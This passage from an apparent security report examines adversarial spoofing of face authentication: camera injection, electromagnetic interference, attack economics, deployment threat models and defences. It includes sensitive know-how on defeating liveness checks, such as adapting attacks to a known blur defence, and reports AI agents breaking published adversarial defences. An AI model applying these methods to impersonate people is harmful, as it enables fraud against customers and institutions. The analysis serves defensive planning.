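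Age checks, which use liveness detection but don't have to match a face to a particular person, provide a larger comparison. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested the providers used by adult websites in Europe with screen replays and two kinds of camera injection. Every provider was fooled by at least one combination of method and false image, and one was fooled by all of them. Three providers asked users to change their facial expression, but prepared material still got through. Even 3D computer models, which lacked fine facial movements and a torso, succeeded seven times in ten.

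No single method worked against every provider, so an attacker first had to find the right combination. But once someone finds it, they can package or automate it for others.

ATLAS added a demonstration of live face swapping in 2025. The red team of iProov, a British identity-verification company, injected face-swapped video into mobile identity checks and passed both the checks that only watch the user and those that ask for movements. The video included no pattern calculated against the matcher. iProov sells defences against this kind of attack, so it benefits if banks take the threat seriously, and ATLAS doesn't name the products tested or report a success rate. The claim is believable because Borgogno and Bernardo's study and the Shanghai fraud support it, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

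### Interference with the camera's own signal

An attacker can also disturb the picture between the lens and the software without controlling the phone. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), who developed Ghost Attack, tested this with radio waves in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*. They placed a transmitting coil close to an unmodified Samsung phone while its front camera filmed faces on a laptop screen. The interference added coloured vertical lines to the video.

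The researchers compared recordings of 50 people with and without the lines, using six open-source matchers and one commercial product. With the match threshold set for a false match rate between 0.1% and 5%, the interference made the matchers reject up to 100% of genuine pairs. They chose the signal for its visible effect on the picture and didn't optimise it against any matcher, so the attack needs no knowledge of the target's model.

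This is dodging, or a way of making the system fail. Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest that someone who has taken another person's phone might use the method to unlock it, but making the matcher reject faces would only keep the phone locked. The researchers didn't demonstrate impersonation, and they didn't test the liveness check or the phone's own face unlock.

Interference could still help an intruder indirectly. If the camera at an office door stops recognising anyone, employees may ask a colleague to let them in, or the employer may switch to a weaker method until someone repairs the camera. The attacker would have to keep the coil very near the camera, which limits the opportunity.

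### No confirmed crime with a calculated pattern

There appears to be no publicly confirmed crime in which someone passed face authentication with a computed adversarial pattern. The Shanghai fraudsters animated photographs, the ABN AMRO fraudster used doctored selfies, and the Hong Kong groups swapped faces or blended portraits. RealAI said it had opened a bank account online with its patterned glasses, but that was a company test, and MITRE's printed patch was also part of an exercise.

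The blends come closest to adversarial spoofing because they exploit the matcher's tolerance, which lets one picture match two people without being a true likeness of either. But ordinary face-swap tools can produce them, and nobody has reported that these fraudsters used a matcher to adjust an image or searched for changes that would raise the match score.

The absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. ABN AMRO's investigation began because a person noticed that a man's face didn't belong with a woman's document. An image with changes too small to see would give a reviewer no such clue, and a bank that later discovered the fraud might record it as a deepfake. Banks also have little reason to publish how someone defeated their checks.

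Still, police and prosecutors have described the methods used in several of these cases, and each was simpler than an adversarial attack. Criminals could buy what they needed for a few hundred dollars, and it worked often enough to be profitable. The most likely reason for the missing cases seems to be that fraudsters have rarely needed a calculated pattern. That could change if banks get better at stopping ordinary injected video.

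## Should operators plan for adversarial spoofing?

Fraudsters have rarely needed a calculated pattern to get past face authentication, but operators still have to decide whether to prepare for one. An operator can list adversarial spoofing in its threat model, a written statement of what it protects, from whom, and what those attackers can see, do and spend. This takes a few hours and mainly affects what the operator tests and what it asks its supplier. The operator can also pay for a robust model, which developers train to keep giving the right answer on inputs designed to fool it, but these models are expensive and usually make more mistakes with honest users.

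Operators have good reason to list spoofing as a threat in all three example deployments, but a much weaker reason to pay for defenses against it. Whether paying is justified depends mostly on how often attacks occur, which nobody knows.

### The case for planning and the objections to it

The basic reason to plan is that even a very low false match rate puts no upper limit on how often an attacker can succeed. The risk may be smaller than laboratory results suggest, because attacks often succeed less on real products. AdvColor's success rate fell from 96% in the laboratory to 10.6% and 3.2% on real products, but Yang and colleagues' printed masks got past complete commercial systems for about half of the pairs tested. An operator that hasn't tested its own product therefore knows little about whether its risk is high or low.

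Faces are also public, and people can't replace them. A bank can reset a stolen password, but a good photograph of a customer stays useful to an attacker for years. The photograph helps an ordinary deepfake just as much, though, which weakens this argument for worrying about calculated patterns. If the operator replaces its matcher, a pattern fitted to the old one may stop working, while a plain photograph of the victim will still match.

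Many checkpoints are unattended, so an attacker doesn't need to look normal. Fitzsimmons and Czajka consider indoor security systems and kiosks vulnerable to their reflection attack because the equipment could fit in a laptop bag and takes little skill to use. Their attack was poor at impersonating a chosen victim, but better attacks could also exploit unattended cameras. However, the lack of supervision helps every kind of intruder. Someone who can stand at an office door with special equipment can also wait there and follow an employee in.

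The strongest arguments concern money. An attacker can reuse some methods, which spreads the cost of preparing them, and will look for a new method when an easier one stops working. If s is the chance of success, V the value of a success, c the cost of one attempt, F the cost of preparing the method and n the number of attempts that share this cost, then

expected profit per attempt = s × V − c − F/n.

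Suppose that a fraudulently opened bank account is worth $1,000. With invented figures for the rest, the choice might look like this:

| Method | Chance of success | Cost per attempt | Preparation | Attempts | Expected profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face swap | 20% | $16 | None | Any number | $184 |
| Calculated pattern | 30% | $20 | $10,000 | 50 | $80 |
| Calculated pattern | 30% | $20 | $10,000 | 500 | $260 |
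| Face swap after the bank improves its deepfake detector | 1% | $16 | None | Any number | −$6 |

The face swap is the better choice for a fraudster who expects to make 50 attempts, even though it fails more often than the calculated pattern. The pattern becomes the better choice above about 104 attempts, or as soon as the bank's detector stops the face swap from working, provided the pattern itself keeps working. A bank that notices the pattern after 30 attempts, or changes its model by then, can prevent the fraudster from recovering the $10,000.

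Closing an easy route doesn't always push attackers towards calculated patterns. If a bank makes it harder to inject video, it hinders calculated images as well as face swaps. A better deepfake detector could push attackers towards calculated patterns, because the detector is itself a model that a calculated change might fool. Fraudsters might also stop attacking face recognition and trick customers into transferring the money themselves.

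### What real attackers do

The objection that attackers can succeed with simpler fraud comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at two universities and several companies, including Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples.

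The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, the model gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority simply differed from anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, but research papers seldom measure working time. Of 88 papers on adversarial attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between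 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

Apruzzese and colleagues provide good evidence about phishing, and it fits the recorded face fraud. But they did not study any face authentication system, and they concede that they can't prove real attackers never use gradients. They call for better ways to recognise adversarial examples after an attack, since an incident report may not reveal how someone made a false image.

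The threat is also broader than the paper's title. An attacker without gradients, which guide a white-box search, can still use trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises this possibility for malware, where an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones. AdvColor worked similarly, using only "live" or "fake" answers. So even if criminals never compute gradients, some may still search for a model's errors.

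Sceptics continue to make this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, describes most defences in that field as expensive and of little benefit. However, it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real cases are lacking, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Whether researchers assume too much

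Even a determined attacker may not get the access that researchers assume. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could see and do with their systems. Only 4.1% described a system open to a white-box attack, and 34.6% one open to a black-box attack.

The number of queries that outsiders could make tended towards the extremes:

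| Queries available to outsiders | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |

The remaining respondents didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues compared these limits with the number of queries required by 11 published black-box attacks. Eight of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, which is more than most of the restricted systems allow but far fewer than an unrestricted system allows.

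The researchers conclude that academic threat models often assume too much in the attacker's favor, but also that all six types of attack they studied are possible in practice. Their survey is therefore a poor reason to leave adversarial spoofing out of a threat model. It also covered AI of all kinds, and the team recruited volunteers mainly through social media and online communities. Only 4.8% of them worked in finance or insurance.

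Face authentication is probably more exposed than the average system in the survey, because it has to process pictures from strangers and return a result. A phone that locks after five failures belongs in the survey's group with fewer than 100 queries, but that limit doesn't stop an attacker from using a pattern prepared on another model. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on this kind of transfer, where the attacker knows neither the model nor its training data.

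### A survey about visible attacks

Cao and colleagues, who developed AdvColor, surveyed people in industry on how the threat from visible attacks, such as patches and coloured light, compares with that from image changes too small to notice. Of the respondents, 78% thought visible attacks more harmful, and 98% thought them easier to carry out. All agreed that cheap equipment makes an attack more threatening, and over 90% also mentioned simple equipment and the ability to produce many false images quickly.

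These answers fit the economics above, but the survey is weak evidence of how large the threat is. The researchers recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $20 for about half an hour. Respondents said they worked in industry and knew at least something about adversarial attacks, but the researchers don't describe checking either claim independently. The number of respondents is also uncertain. It is 40 in the text, but the table of ages and jobs adds up to 50, and some of the percentages, such as 96%, are impossible with 40 people.

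Respondents were also rating the researchers' own attack, AdvColor, after reading descriptions of each attack and its performance. The researchers had designed AdvColor to be simple and presented it that way, so it is unsurprising that 96% chose it as the easiest to carry out. A survey by people with no attack of their own to promote might have produced a different ranking.

Half of Cao and colleagues' respondents said that customers had already reported problems with such attacks. If this answer were reliable, it would mean that many incidents are missing from the public record. But the main text describes these as visible attacks and the appendix as adversarial attacks in general, and some respondents may have counted plain photographs. The paper gives no details of any incident.

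### Why Raff and colleagues advise most firms against robust models

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most firms have no immediate need for a robust model, and that most can reduce the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model, for example by requiring a second form of identification. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the result is usually less accurate.

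Raff and colleagues also doubt that anyone with white-box access would use an adversarial attack, since someone with that much access usually has easier options. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could alter the patient's written record instead. This argument is incomplete for face recognition, because an attacker without white-box access may be able to calculate a pattern on a public matcher that also fools the deployed one. They cite research in which attacks based on imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. They still class attacks that fool a model from outside as realistic, and adversarial spoofing is one of these.

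Three of Raff and colleagues' case studies involve faces. In one, researchers put a sticker with a printed pattern on a hat to prevent recognition. Raff and colleagues think the attack would defeat itself, because an obvious sticker shows that the wearer is hiding something. That seems right where a guard is present, but nobody would notice the sticker at an unguarded door. They also point out that the attack worked much less well on other models.

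In another case, a face recognition service exposed its training data and code through a misconfigured web service. Anyone who found them could have prepared a white-box attack. Here Raff and colleagues do recommend robust methods, as a second line of defence behind ordinary security.

In the last case, the Shanghai tax fraud, operators who had planned for spoofing would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key, or at least checked their fingerprints. A robust matcher would probably have helped little, since the fraudsters had real photographs of the right people. In-person registration would have removed the convenience of remote checks, but it might have been worth it for a tax system that handles large invoices.

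The paper's advice is narrower than its title. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and successful suppliers of AI models, which face persistent or well-funded attackers. They also expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest way in eventually if firms improve only their ordinary security. For the bank in this report, the paper supports planning more than it argues against it.

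An employer securing an office door has less reason to disagree with them. Anderson (2021) was part of a test team that attacked Microsoft's own AI systems. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, he similarly found that access controls and permissions were still the most important protection.

### When a less accurate model is worth having

Raff and colleagues offer a simple model of the costs. The ordinary model has accuracy A, and making it robust lowers this by z. Attacks make up a share p of all checks. A successful attack costs c_a, and an ordinary error costs c_n. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, but that the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is wrong about anything else. The two models then cost the same when

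c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).

Each side adds the cost of ordinary errors to the cost of attacks. Subtracting c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides and collecting the attack terms gives

c_a·p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z,

and therefore

z = c_a·p·A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p).

This is the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting. (The paper's later formulas omit a z and reverse a sign, so this result comes from its first equation.) If both kinds of error cost the same, z is p × A. In Raff and colleagues' example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of checks are attacks, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

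Equal costs are unrealistic for a bank. Most of its ordinary errors are genuine customers who have to try again or call the helpdesk, while a successful attacker may get a loan. Suppose that the ordinary model is 98% accurate, one check in 100,000 is an attack, a successful attack costs $5,000 and an ordinary error costs $2. All of these figures are invented. Then

z = (5,000 × 0.00001 × 0.98) / (2 × 0.99999 + 5,000 × 0.00001) = 0.049 / 2.05,

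or about 2.4 percentage points. With equal costs, it would be about 0.001 points. Over a million checks, the two models break even like this:

| | Ordinary model | Robust model, 2.4 points less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 20,000, costing $40,000 | 43,900, costing $87,800 |
| Successful attacks | 10, costing $50,000 | 0.4 on average, costing $2,200 |
| Total cost | $90,000 | $90,000 |

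The bank would be paying for its security mainly with the patience of about 24,000 more honest customers. Whether that is sensible depends heavily on the share of checks that are attacks:

| Share of checks that are attacks | Attacks per million checks | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.02 points |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 0.24 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2.4 points |
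| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 19.6 points |

A bank that expects one attack in 10 million checks should reject almost any loss of accuracy, while a bank that expects one in 10,000 should accept a large loss. The bank should count only attacks that the robust model would stop, which excludes ordinary face swaps unless that model also detects them better. The rate of these attacks can also change quickly, because one group's method may spread to many others.

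Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of decisions by hand. If reviewers examine n decisions and find no attacks, they can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 3/n of all decisions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a bank would have to examine 300,000 decisions and find no attacks. The reviewers would also have to recognise an attack when they saw one, which they may be unable to do if the changes to the image are too small to see.

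The formula is probably too favourable to robust models, because it assumes that they stop nearly every attack. If attacks succeed with probability s₁ against the ordinary model and s₂ against the robust one, the acceptable loss becomes

z = c_a·p(s₁ − s₂) / (c_n(1 − p)).

When Cao and colleagues retrained their liveness model to resist coloured light, AdvColor's success rate against the whole pipeline fell only from 94% to 77% in simulation. With the bank's other figures unchanged, an improvement of that size would justify losing about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The retrained model seems to have lost much more. Its score for separating live faces from fakes under normal light fell from 0.98 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This score isn't the same as accuracy, and better defences may exist, but on these figures the bank would be worse off with the retrained model.

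Building the model is an additional cost. If a robust model stopped nearly every attack and was only one point less accurate, it would save the bank about $28,500 per million checks before that cost. A development cost of $500,000 would then take about 17.5 million checks to recover. A supplier that serves many banks could spread this cost far more easily than a single bank.

### Whether AI agents lower the skill required

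Most of the hypothetical $10,000 in preparation costs would pay for skilled work, which AI agents may make much cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues' poster quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought the calculation in an adversarial attack was cheap and the main expense was engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature. AI agents now do that kind of programming. If preparation cost only $500, the calculated pattern would earn $270 per attempt over 50 attempts, well above the face swap's $184.

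The most direct evidence comes from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can break published defences against adversarial images. It gave an agent each defence's paper and code and asked for images that would fool the defence. The set contained 51 defences from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. The paper's agent broke 75% of the simplified defences using Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real defences broke 21%.

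These numbers rose quickly. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* that appeared at a conference later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37%. Current models are far more capable, so their success rates are probably much higher. By 2026, according to *Claudini*, AI agents were also inventing attack methods that beat published ones, although they were attacking language models they had full access to.

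An agent that can do this could take over much of the expert work in adversarial spoofing. But Carlini and colleagues tested digital images and gave the agent the defence's code. To fool a door camera, an attacker has to stand in front of it with a printed attack that works under the local lighting, and pass a liveness check within a limited number of attempts. The bank is more exposed, because injecting an image directly into the software avoids most of these problems.

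CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, offer a parallel. *Robot Visions* (2026) presents a complete CAPTCHA-solving program built with AI-assisted coding, and a second version that needed only written instructions to an AI model. The paper concludes that anyone with an AI assistant can now build such tools. However, solving a CAPTCHA is easier to practise than impersonating a bank customer, because a failed attempt has almost no consequences.

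People may not need an agent if someone else offers the method as a service. Leonenkova and colleagues demonstrated a service that turns an uploaded photograph into patterns the user can show on a phone. The physical patterns only prevent recognition, but a similar service for impersonation would let a fraudster attack without understanding the method.

AI also makes simpler attacks easier to carry out. *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that attackers use agents to steal login details. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes a ready-made kit that makes fake photos and videos appear to come from a live camera. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) covers research by Socure, which sells identity checks, that suggests AI may be drawing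 new people into fraud. Socure would benefit if businesses believed this, but it is plausible.

Cheap automation also makes unreliable methods more attractive. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers accept many failures when each attempt costs little, since a few successes can pay for all of them. A pattern that works 3% of the time may become profitable if an agent can prepare and submit it for a few cents, unless the bank limits attempts.

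Agents have probably already lowered the skill that adversarial spoofing requires. There is no good evidence yet that they have made it a better choice than an ordinary face swap, and there appears to be no published test of an agent against a deployed face authentication system. Operators should expect the gap between adversarial spoofing and face swaps to narrow, and shouldn't rely on a shortage of experts for protection.

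### Threat models for the three deployments

A useful threat model fits on a page and lists the attacker's easier options alongside adversarial spoofing. The entries below are judgements, and an operator would replace them with details of its own system.

| | Phone unlocking | Opening a bank account remotely | Unguarded office door |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator protects | Messages, personal data and apps on a lost or stolen phone | The bank's money, and people whose identities a fraudster might use | Staff, equipment and confidential information |
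| Likely attackers | Thieves, or someone who knows the owner | Organised fraudsters who try many identities | Thieves, former employees, or an insider with accomplices |
| What they can see | Whether the phone unlocks, and often photographs of the owner | The app, its answers and sometimes the supplier's name | Whether the door opens, and often photographs of staff |
| What they can do | Make a few attempts on the stolen phone, after practising on another of the same model | Control the applicant's phone and inject video | Wear or hold up anything, return on other days, and perhaps corrupt an enrolment |
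| What they might spend | Usually less than the phone and its contents are worth | Hundreds or thousands of dollars, spread over many accounts | Anything from a few dollars to a large sum, depending on what is inside |
| Easier options | Watching the owner enter the passcode | A face swap or blended portrait | Following an employee in |
| Adversarial attack to list | A pattern or altered print prepared on another phone | A calculated change added to injected video | A worn pattern, or one that an insider wears while enrolling |

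Listing an attack here gives the operator a reason to ask the supplier for test results, to include the attack in its own tests and to decide in advance what evidence would justify spending more. It doesn't commit the operator to buying a defence. The evidence to justify spending more might be a supplier's report of calculated images in real applications for the bank, or an enrolment photograph of somebody wearing strangely patterned glasses for an employer.

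The phone maker has the best case for paying for a robust model, because a single reusable spoofing method could work on every phone of the same design. It can also spread the cost, since a $10 million project would add 10 cents to the price of each of 100 million phones. But every owner would face the model's lower accuracy many times a day, and some might turn off face unlock and choose a weak passcode.

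The bank faces the most persistent attackers and loses the most when they succeed, but it should probably spend first on preventing injected video, which would stop both ordinary and calculated images. After that, a robust liveness model makes sense if tests show that calculated images still get through and if the model's loss of accuracy is acceptable by the bank's own figures.

The case for a robust model is weakest at the office door. An employer whose 1,000 staff each pass the door four times a day, 250 days a year, makes a million checks annually. Suppose one of these is an attack and the other costs are the same as the bank's. A robust model that is one point less accurate would save about $4,850 in attack losses, but its extra errors would cost $20,000. The result changes if a single intruder could do $5 million of damage, as might happen at a laboratory or a data centre. But an employer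 with that much at risk probably shouldn't leave the door unguarded, or let anyone open it with a face alone.

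## Defences in the models and around them

An operator can make the liveness check and the matcher harder to fool, or change the rest of the system so that an attacker gains less by fooling them. Most research is on the first approach, but tests on faces suggest that the resulting defences stop known attacks much better than new ones, so much of the protection has to come from the rest of the system.

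### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, developers show a model many labelled images and adjust its parameters to reduce the average error. Adversarial training adds an attack to every step. The training software first changes the images in whatever way causes the most errors, then adjusts the parameters to reduce those errors. If θ stands for the parameters, y for the right answer and δ for a change to the image x, the task is to

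choose θ to minimise the average over images of [ the maximum over allowed δ of error(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Researchers call adversarial training a min-max problem because an inner search finds the allowed change to each image that makes the error largest, and an outer search adjusts the model to make that worst-case error as small as possible. Suppose one version of a liveness check misclassifies 2% of ordinary images and 60% of images under the worst allowed change, while another misclassifies 8% and 25%. Ordinary training leads to the first version and adversarial training to the second. Genuine users would then see the error rate rise from 2% to 8%.

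Adversarial training exposes a model only to the kinds of changes that developers allow the search for attacks to try. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that models trained this way resist particular attacks but remain vulnerable to attacks that work differently. Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. This guarantee helps against faint noise in an injected file, but it doesn't cover a bold pattern on a pair of glasses, which changes some pixels completely.

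Recent work tries to defend against a wider range of attacks. *StyleAT* (2026) adjusts an existing matcher instead of training a new one, and balances accuracy on clean images against resistance to both visible changes to a face's appearance and changes too small to see. The training takes a few days, so a supplier could repeat it. Robustness still varies between models. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tried its impersonation attack on several matchers built to be robust, and found one vulnerable while other adversarially trained matchers resisted.

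### Cleaning images and detecting attacks

An operator can also process the image before it reaches the matcher, without changing the matcher itself. Blurring, compression or a denoising network may erase a calculated pattern while leaving the face recognisable. This needs few resources, but it also removes detail from genuine users' images, which can cause false rejections. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that avoid some of these rejections by cleaning only the images a detector has flagged.

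A detector is a separate model trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones. It is easy to add to an existing product, and the system can refuse any image the detector flags. But the detector learns from examples, as a liveness check does, so an unfamiliar attack may lack the traces it has learned to look for.

### Ten defences against coloured light

Cao and colleagues tested ten published defences against AdvColor, their attack that shines coloured light on a printed photograph. Two were detectors. They combined the other eight with the liveness model CDCN++ and trained each version from scratch, mostly on a mixture of coloured and ordinary images. They then added their own defence, ColorAT. The scores below measure how well live faces were told from fakes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

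| Defence | Score on ordinary images | Score with coloured images included | Coloured images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two denoising methods | 0.76 and 0.87 | 0.50 and 0.54 | 56% and 44% |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.51 | 51% |
| Best of the eight existing methods | 0.98 | 0.60 | 40% |
| ColorAT | 0.86 | 0.79 | 19% |

The eight existing methods misclassified between 40% and 58% of coloured images. These rates appear to include live faces rejected as well as prints accepted. The two detectors scored 0.52 and 0.71, so one was barely better than guessing. The denoisers probably failed because they remove fine, irregular changes, whereas coloured light changes the whole picture smoothly.

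ColorAT is adversarial training in which the allowed change is colour. At each step, it looks for the single colour that causes the most errors in a small batch of training images, then adjusts the model to reduce those errors. The retrained model's misclassification rate was 19%, less than half that of the best existing method, but the colours in that test had not been fitted to ColorAT. When Cao and colleagues ran a fresh AdvColor search against the retrained model, 85% of the fakes passed the liveness check and 77% passed the whole pipeline. The search needed more than 33,000 queries on average, at least a third more than before.

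The gap may be partly because ColorAT trained the model against an easier attack, with one colour for a whole batch, while AdvColor can choose a different colour for each photograph. A stronger search during training might help, but it would take more computation. As it stands, ColorAT slows the attacker somewhat and makes the liveness check noticeably worse for everyone else.

### The 2025 challenge

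In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) describe a competition that compared defences on the same images. The organisers, from the Portuguese company Youverse and the University of Coimbra among others, gave entrants clean photographs and copies altered by ten attack methods. Entrants could build a detector for altered images, a matcher that still worked on them, or both. Ten groups asked for the data, and the paper covers the best five.

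The final test used four attack methods, three of them new to the entrants. The organisers calculated the attacks on ArcFace, a public matcher that no entrant had to defend, so every attack relied on transfer to other models. The last column of the detection results applies each error rate to a million genuine bank customers.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged | Genuine customers flagged per million |
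|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% | 34,700 |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% | 169,800 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 4,300 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 152,100 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0 |

BioLab's first entry won, missing only 0.19% of attacks. Its makers trained it to recognise each of the ten attack methods separately and added up the scores, which seems to have helped it detect new methods. But if a bank faced ten attacks in a million checks, this detector would flag about 3,470 genuine customers for every attack. Team-Roma's detector would miss about one of the ten attacks but flag an eighth as many genuine customers, so a bank might well prefer it.

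The detectors had most trouble with a plain grid of black lines over the face, which an attacker can draw without any calculation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, Team-Roma's detector scored 0.99 overall but 0.77 on the grid. A high average can therefore hide a weakness that an attacker could find by accident.

Matchers did worse than detectors. The table shows each team's best entry and its error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

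| Team and defence | Equal error rate on clean images | Impersonation with a known attack method | Impersonation with a new attack method | Overall score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma, blurring | 4.1% | 19.8% | 6.1% | 0.51 |
| Gradient Ascent, image restoration | 12.9% | 13.9% | 10.9% | 0.42 |
| SaeidUCC, adversarial training | 39.2% | 46.8% | 47.1% | 0.24 |

Team-Roma won with a ready-made matcher and a simple blur, though part of its lead came from starting with a much better matcher. The adversarially trained entry came last, but it misjudged 39% of clean pairs, so its failure is very weak evidence about adversarial training. The overall scores also include the grid and another crude corruption of the image, which keep genuine users out without letting an impostor in. These attacks prevented recognition in 54% to nearly 100% of cases.

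All of these matchers are far less accurate than commercial ones. Even the best would accept about one stranger in 24 at its equal error rate, while current products can run at a rate of one in a million. The challenge is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting what a bank's system would withstand.

### Why the attacker should know the defence

The organisers of the challenge prepared every attack in advance, before seeing any defence. A real attacker who learns that a product blurs its images can put the blur into the calculation. If B is the blur, the attacker's task becomes

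choose δ to maximise cos(E(B(x + δ)), e_target).

An attacker can include a defence such as blurring in the search for an adversarial pattern, so that the search keeps only patterns that survive it. If the defence changes the image at random, the attacker can average over many random versions, as with changes in pose and light. If it also includes a detector, the attacker can add the detector's score to the search's objective. These attacks may fail, but a defence that hasn't been tested against them has been tested only against attacks that ignore it.

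Testing one kind of attack isn't enough either. Xu and colleagues attacked two public liveness models digitally, once with only the models' scores and once with full access. These are the shares of fakes that each model accepted:

| Liveness model | No attack | 10 queries | 1,000 queries | Full access, 1 step | Full access, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDCN | 11.2% | 45.6% | 62.3% | 14.5% | 40.8% |
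| SAFAS | 15.1% | 16.9% | 22.9% | 93.1% | 100% |

A supplier who tested SAFAS only with queries would think it fairly robust, but an attacker with a copy of the model could defeat it at once. Against CDCN, the query attack did better (62.3%) than the attack that used full access (40.8%). That result should make a tester suspicious, because anyone with full access can also run the query attack. The true risk to CDCN from such an attacker is therefore at least 62.3%, and the 40.8% mainly reflects a poorly chosen attack.

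An operator usually can't run such tests itself, but it can ask its supplier who carried out the attack, whether they knew how the defence worked, and how long they had to adapt to it. If the supplier has only tried old attacks on a new model, the result deserves little weight. AI agents have broken more than a third of the published research defences in AutoAdvExBench, so keeping a defence's design secret is unlikely to protect it for long.

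### Sensors and challenges

A camera that measures depth or infrared light stops most flat prints and screens and takes no extra time. Its main drawback is that it excludes customers whose devices lack the hardware, including most people on laptops. DepthFake showed that a second projector can deceive a depth camera, and a partial mask on a living face has real depth. Combining depth, infrared and colour forces the attacker to fool all three measurements with one object. However, an attacker who controls the device may be able to fake the sensor's data as well as the picture.

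Asking users to make a randomly chosen movement stops still photographs and most old recordings, but often doesn't stop real-time face swaps. It also doesn't stop a live person wearing a pattern computed to fool the face recognition model. The check takes genuine users several seconds, and some fail it because they misunderstand the instruction. People who can't make the movement need another way to authenticate.

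In a light challenge, the phone's screen flashes a random sequence of colours chosen by the server, which checks that the face reflects the right colours at the right moments. With six flashes and four possible colours, there are 4^6 = 4,096 sequences, so a video prepared in advance would match by luck about 0.02% of the time. A curved face also reflects the light differently from a flat sheet. But someone wearing an adversarial pattern still passes, and software that adds the right colours to a false face in real time may pass as well. The flashing is unpleasant for some users and unsafe for people with photosensitive epilepsy, and its reflection is hard to measure in bright sunlight.

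Xu and colleagues recommend sending out a signal, with light or another sensor, and checking its effect for medium and high-value transactions. They would limit single-image checks to low-value transactions on trusted hardware. The reasoning is sound, since the attacker has to respond to a signal that didn't exist a moment earlier. However, they tested only the single-image models, so their ranking of the alternatives is a judgement. They also work for Amazon, which sells face recognition.

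The server must also do its own timing. Xu and colleagues warn against trusting a time reported by the user's device, because an attacker who can alter the device's clock could gain time to prepare a false answer.

### Proving which camera took the picture

No improvement in image analysis will reliably stop an injected photograph of the real person. When Xu and colleagues resubmitted genuine images to three liveness models, as an attacker with stolen copies might, the models accepted 93% to 99% of them.

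Camera attestation guards against injected images. A chip beside the camera holds a secret key and uses it to sign each picture together with a random number from the bank. The bank checks the signature to confirm that this camera took the picture after the bank sent the number. An attacker can't inject a prepared file without the key, and can't reuse an old signed picture because the number has changed. Calculated changes to a signed picture also fail, since altering one pixel makes the signature invalid.

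But a camera will also sign an authentic picture of a mask, a print or patterned glasses, so attestation needs a liveness check beside it. It also needs phone makers, operating systems, app developers and face recognition suppliers to cooperate. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this had yet to happen.

A bank can use device attestation, which relies on the phone's protected hardware to verify that nobody has altered the operating system or the app. This blocks the cheaper injection kits, though an attacker may find a flaw in the phone or use a route that the check doesn't cover. Genuine customers with old or modified phones, or with only a computer and a webcam, will fail the check. Turning them all away would be harsh, so the bank needs a slower alternative for them, which fraudsters will also try to use.

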